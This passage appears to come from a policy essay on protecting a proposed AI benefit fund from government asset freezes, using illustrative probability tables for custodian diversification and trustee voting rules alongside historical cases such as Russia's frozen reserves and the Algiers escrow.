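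Those arrangements work in countries with independent courts and competitive elections, but they would not help people whose government could ignore its own laws. A fund that paid an autocrat, hoping the money would reach the public, might do less good than one that kept control abroad, even if the second were more likely to be frozen by a foreign government. A mixed system could let a government hold its people's share only while it met published conditions, but someone abroad would have to judge whether it met them.

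### Dividing the fund among several states

Suppose each custodian has a 10 percent chance, over some period, of having to freeze what it holds. The number is only an illustration, because there are too few cases to estimate the real risk for an AI fund.

With a single custodian, the fund has a 10 percent chance of losing access to everything. With five custodians holding 20 percent each, the expected loss is still 10 percent of the fund (5 × 10% × 20%). If the five decide independently, the chance that all of them freeze their parts is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent.

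Splitting the fund makes some loss more likely, because there is a 41 percent chance that at least one custodian freezes its part. But for people who live on the payments, occasionally losing a fifth of their income is much better than running a small risk of losing all of it.

The result is very different if the custodians act together. The last row below shows the effect of replacing one of five coordinated custodians with one that is more likely to freeze its part of the fund but decides independently.

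| Custodians | Expected share frozen | Chance that at least one part is frozen | Chance that everything is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with a 10% risk | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Five independent, each with a 10% risk | 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| Five that always act together, with a 10% risk | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Four that act together with a 10% risk, and one independent with a 20% risk | 12% | 28% | 2% |

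Even occasional coordination among custodians removes most of the protection. If there is a 5 percent chance of a crisis in which all five freeze the money together, the chance of losing access to everything is at least 5 percent, or 5,000 times the chance if they acted independently.

Russia's reserves were close to the case in the third row, even though they were spread across several countries and currencies. Custodians in Brussels, Paris, Frankfurt, Luxembourg and Dublin would count as one for this purpose, because an EU regulation binds them all. Adding custodians in New York, London and Tokyo would have helped if those governments had disagreed about the freeze, but in 2022 they did not.

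A fund should therefore choose governments with different alliances, even if some are less reliable individually. In the last row, the independent custodian raises the expected loss from 10 to 12 percent but cuts the chance of losing everything from 10 to 2 percent. That is a good trade for a fund that people need for basic living costs. If that custodian's risk were 60 percent, the expected loss would rise to 20 percent and the trade would look much worse.

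Dividing custody of shares in an American company among several countries would not prevent one government from blocking all the dividends. If five custodians in five countries each held 20 of the foundation's 100 shares, one American order to the company could still stop every dividend.

### Three trustees out of five, or all five

The trustees' voting rule can also block proper payments. Suppose all five trustees must approve a payment, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing a proper one. The chance that all five approve it is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so the rule blocks about 41 percent of proper payments.

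If any three can approve the payment, it fails only when at least three refuse:

| Number of wrongful refusals | Probability | Three of five approve? | All five approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.05% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 32.81% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 7.29% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.81% | No | No |
| 4 | 0.045% | No | No |
| 5 | 0.001% | No | No |

The last three rows add up to about 0.9 percent. Requiring three votes instead of five therefore makes a wrongful block much less common.

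Requiring all five trustees to approve a payment stops more bad payments than requiring only three. If each trustee independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a payment to a corrupt minister, all five would approve it 0.001 percent of the time, and at least three would approve it 0.9 percent of the time. A fund could require three votes for regular payments to the public and all five to change the recipients or sell a large block of shares. One trustee could then delay such a change or sale without cutting off everyone's income.

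These calculations assume that the trustees decide independently. If one government appoints three of them and tells them how to vote, it controls the regular payments even if the other two are honest.

No voting rule binds the state that controls the custodian. Suppose the three-vote rule is in force and there is an independent 10 percent chance that the custodian's state has frozen the account. The payment reaches people only if the trustees approve it and the state has not blocked it, which happens 99.14% × 90%, or 89.2 percent, of the time. The risk of a freeze thus raises the chance of failure from 0.9 percent to 10.8 percent. Adding trustees would barely change this, but spreading the money among independent custodians would at least let part of each payment through.

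### Would anyone freeze a fund for innocent people?

One objection to using the Russian case is that Russia invaded Ukraine, while people waiting for an AI dividend would have done nothing wrong. The governments that froze the reserves needed a serious breach of international law to justify it, and they would struggle to find one to justify freezing a benefit fund. Governments have also become more careful about harming bystanders. In December 2022, for example, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes.

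The objection is right that an invasion is a poor guide to how often a benefit fund would be frozen. A fund that quietly paid poor families would probably face a much lower risk than a government at war. But people who had done nothing wrong still had to wait for their money when Afghanistan's central bank lost its reserves and when Libya's wealth fund stayed frozen after Gaddafi's death. In both cases, foreign governments worried about who would control the money.

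During a war, a government might object to an AI benefit fund's payments if they supported the enemy's population and economy, even if every recipient was a civilian. The fund might also vote on the release of powerful AI systems, and a government that feared the wrong people controlled those votes could block the fund's shares even if it had no objection to the beneficiaries. A fund with no voting rights would be less of a target, but it would give the public less influence over AI.

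The invasion also matters less to the question of legal power. Euroclear Bank obeyed the EU's regulation because it was legally binding, and it would have had to obey a less justified one too unless a court struck it down. The reasons for a freeze affect how likely a government is to order it and how likely it is to survive in court, but the owner loses access on the first day whatever the reasons.

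### When a custodian should be able to withhold money

Another objection is that a custodian who always paid on demand would be dangerous. The Algiers escrow worked because the Bank of England could hold Iran's money until the hostages had left. An AI benefit fund might also need someone who could stop a payment if criminals took over the trustees' accounts or a government planned to keep money that belonged to its citizens.

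This is a good argument for some power to withhold payment, but not for leaving that power to a government's discretion. Everyone could verify that the hostages had left, and the conditions for an AI fund should be similarly factual. Whether an auditor has confirmed that the money will go to individual accounts is much easier to check than whether a country has sound institutions, which people would argue about for years.

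The comparison with Algiers is also limited. Iran and the United States each had something the other wanted, so withholding the money put pressure on a party that could respond. A child entitled to an AI dividend has nothing to hand over in return, so withholding her money can protect it from theft but makes no sense as a bargaining tactic.

A fund could therefore let its custodian delay a suspicious payment for, say, 90 days. After that, the custodian would have to pay unless a tribunal named in the trust agreement extended the delay. If the trustees could not agree on new rules for regular payments, the previous year's rules would still apply, so a delay like the Afghan Fund's would not interrupt payments that had already begun.

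The host state could still override the agreement with a new law or a sanctions order. To prevent that, the state would need to promise in a treaty not to do so, ideally one that mentioned freezes as explicitly as China's agreement with the BIS does. If the state broke the promise, the fund could take it to an international tribunal, but the money would stay under the state's control during the case.
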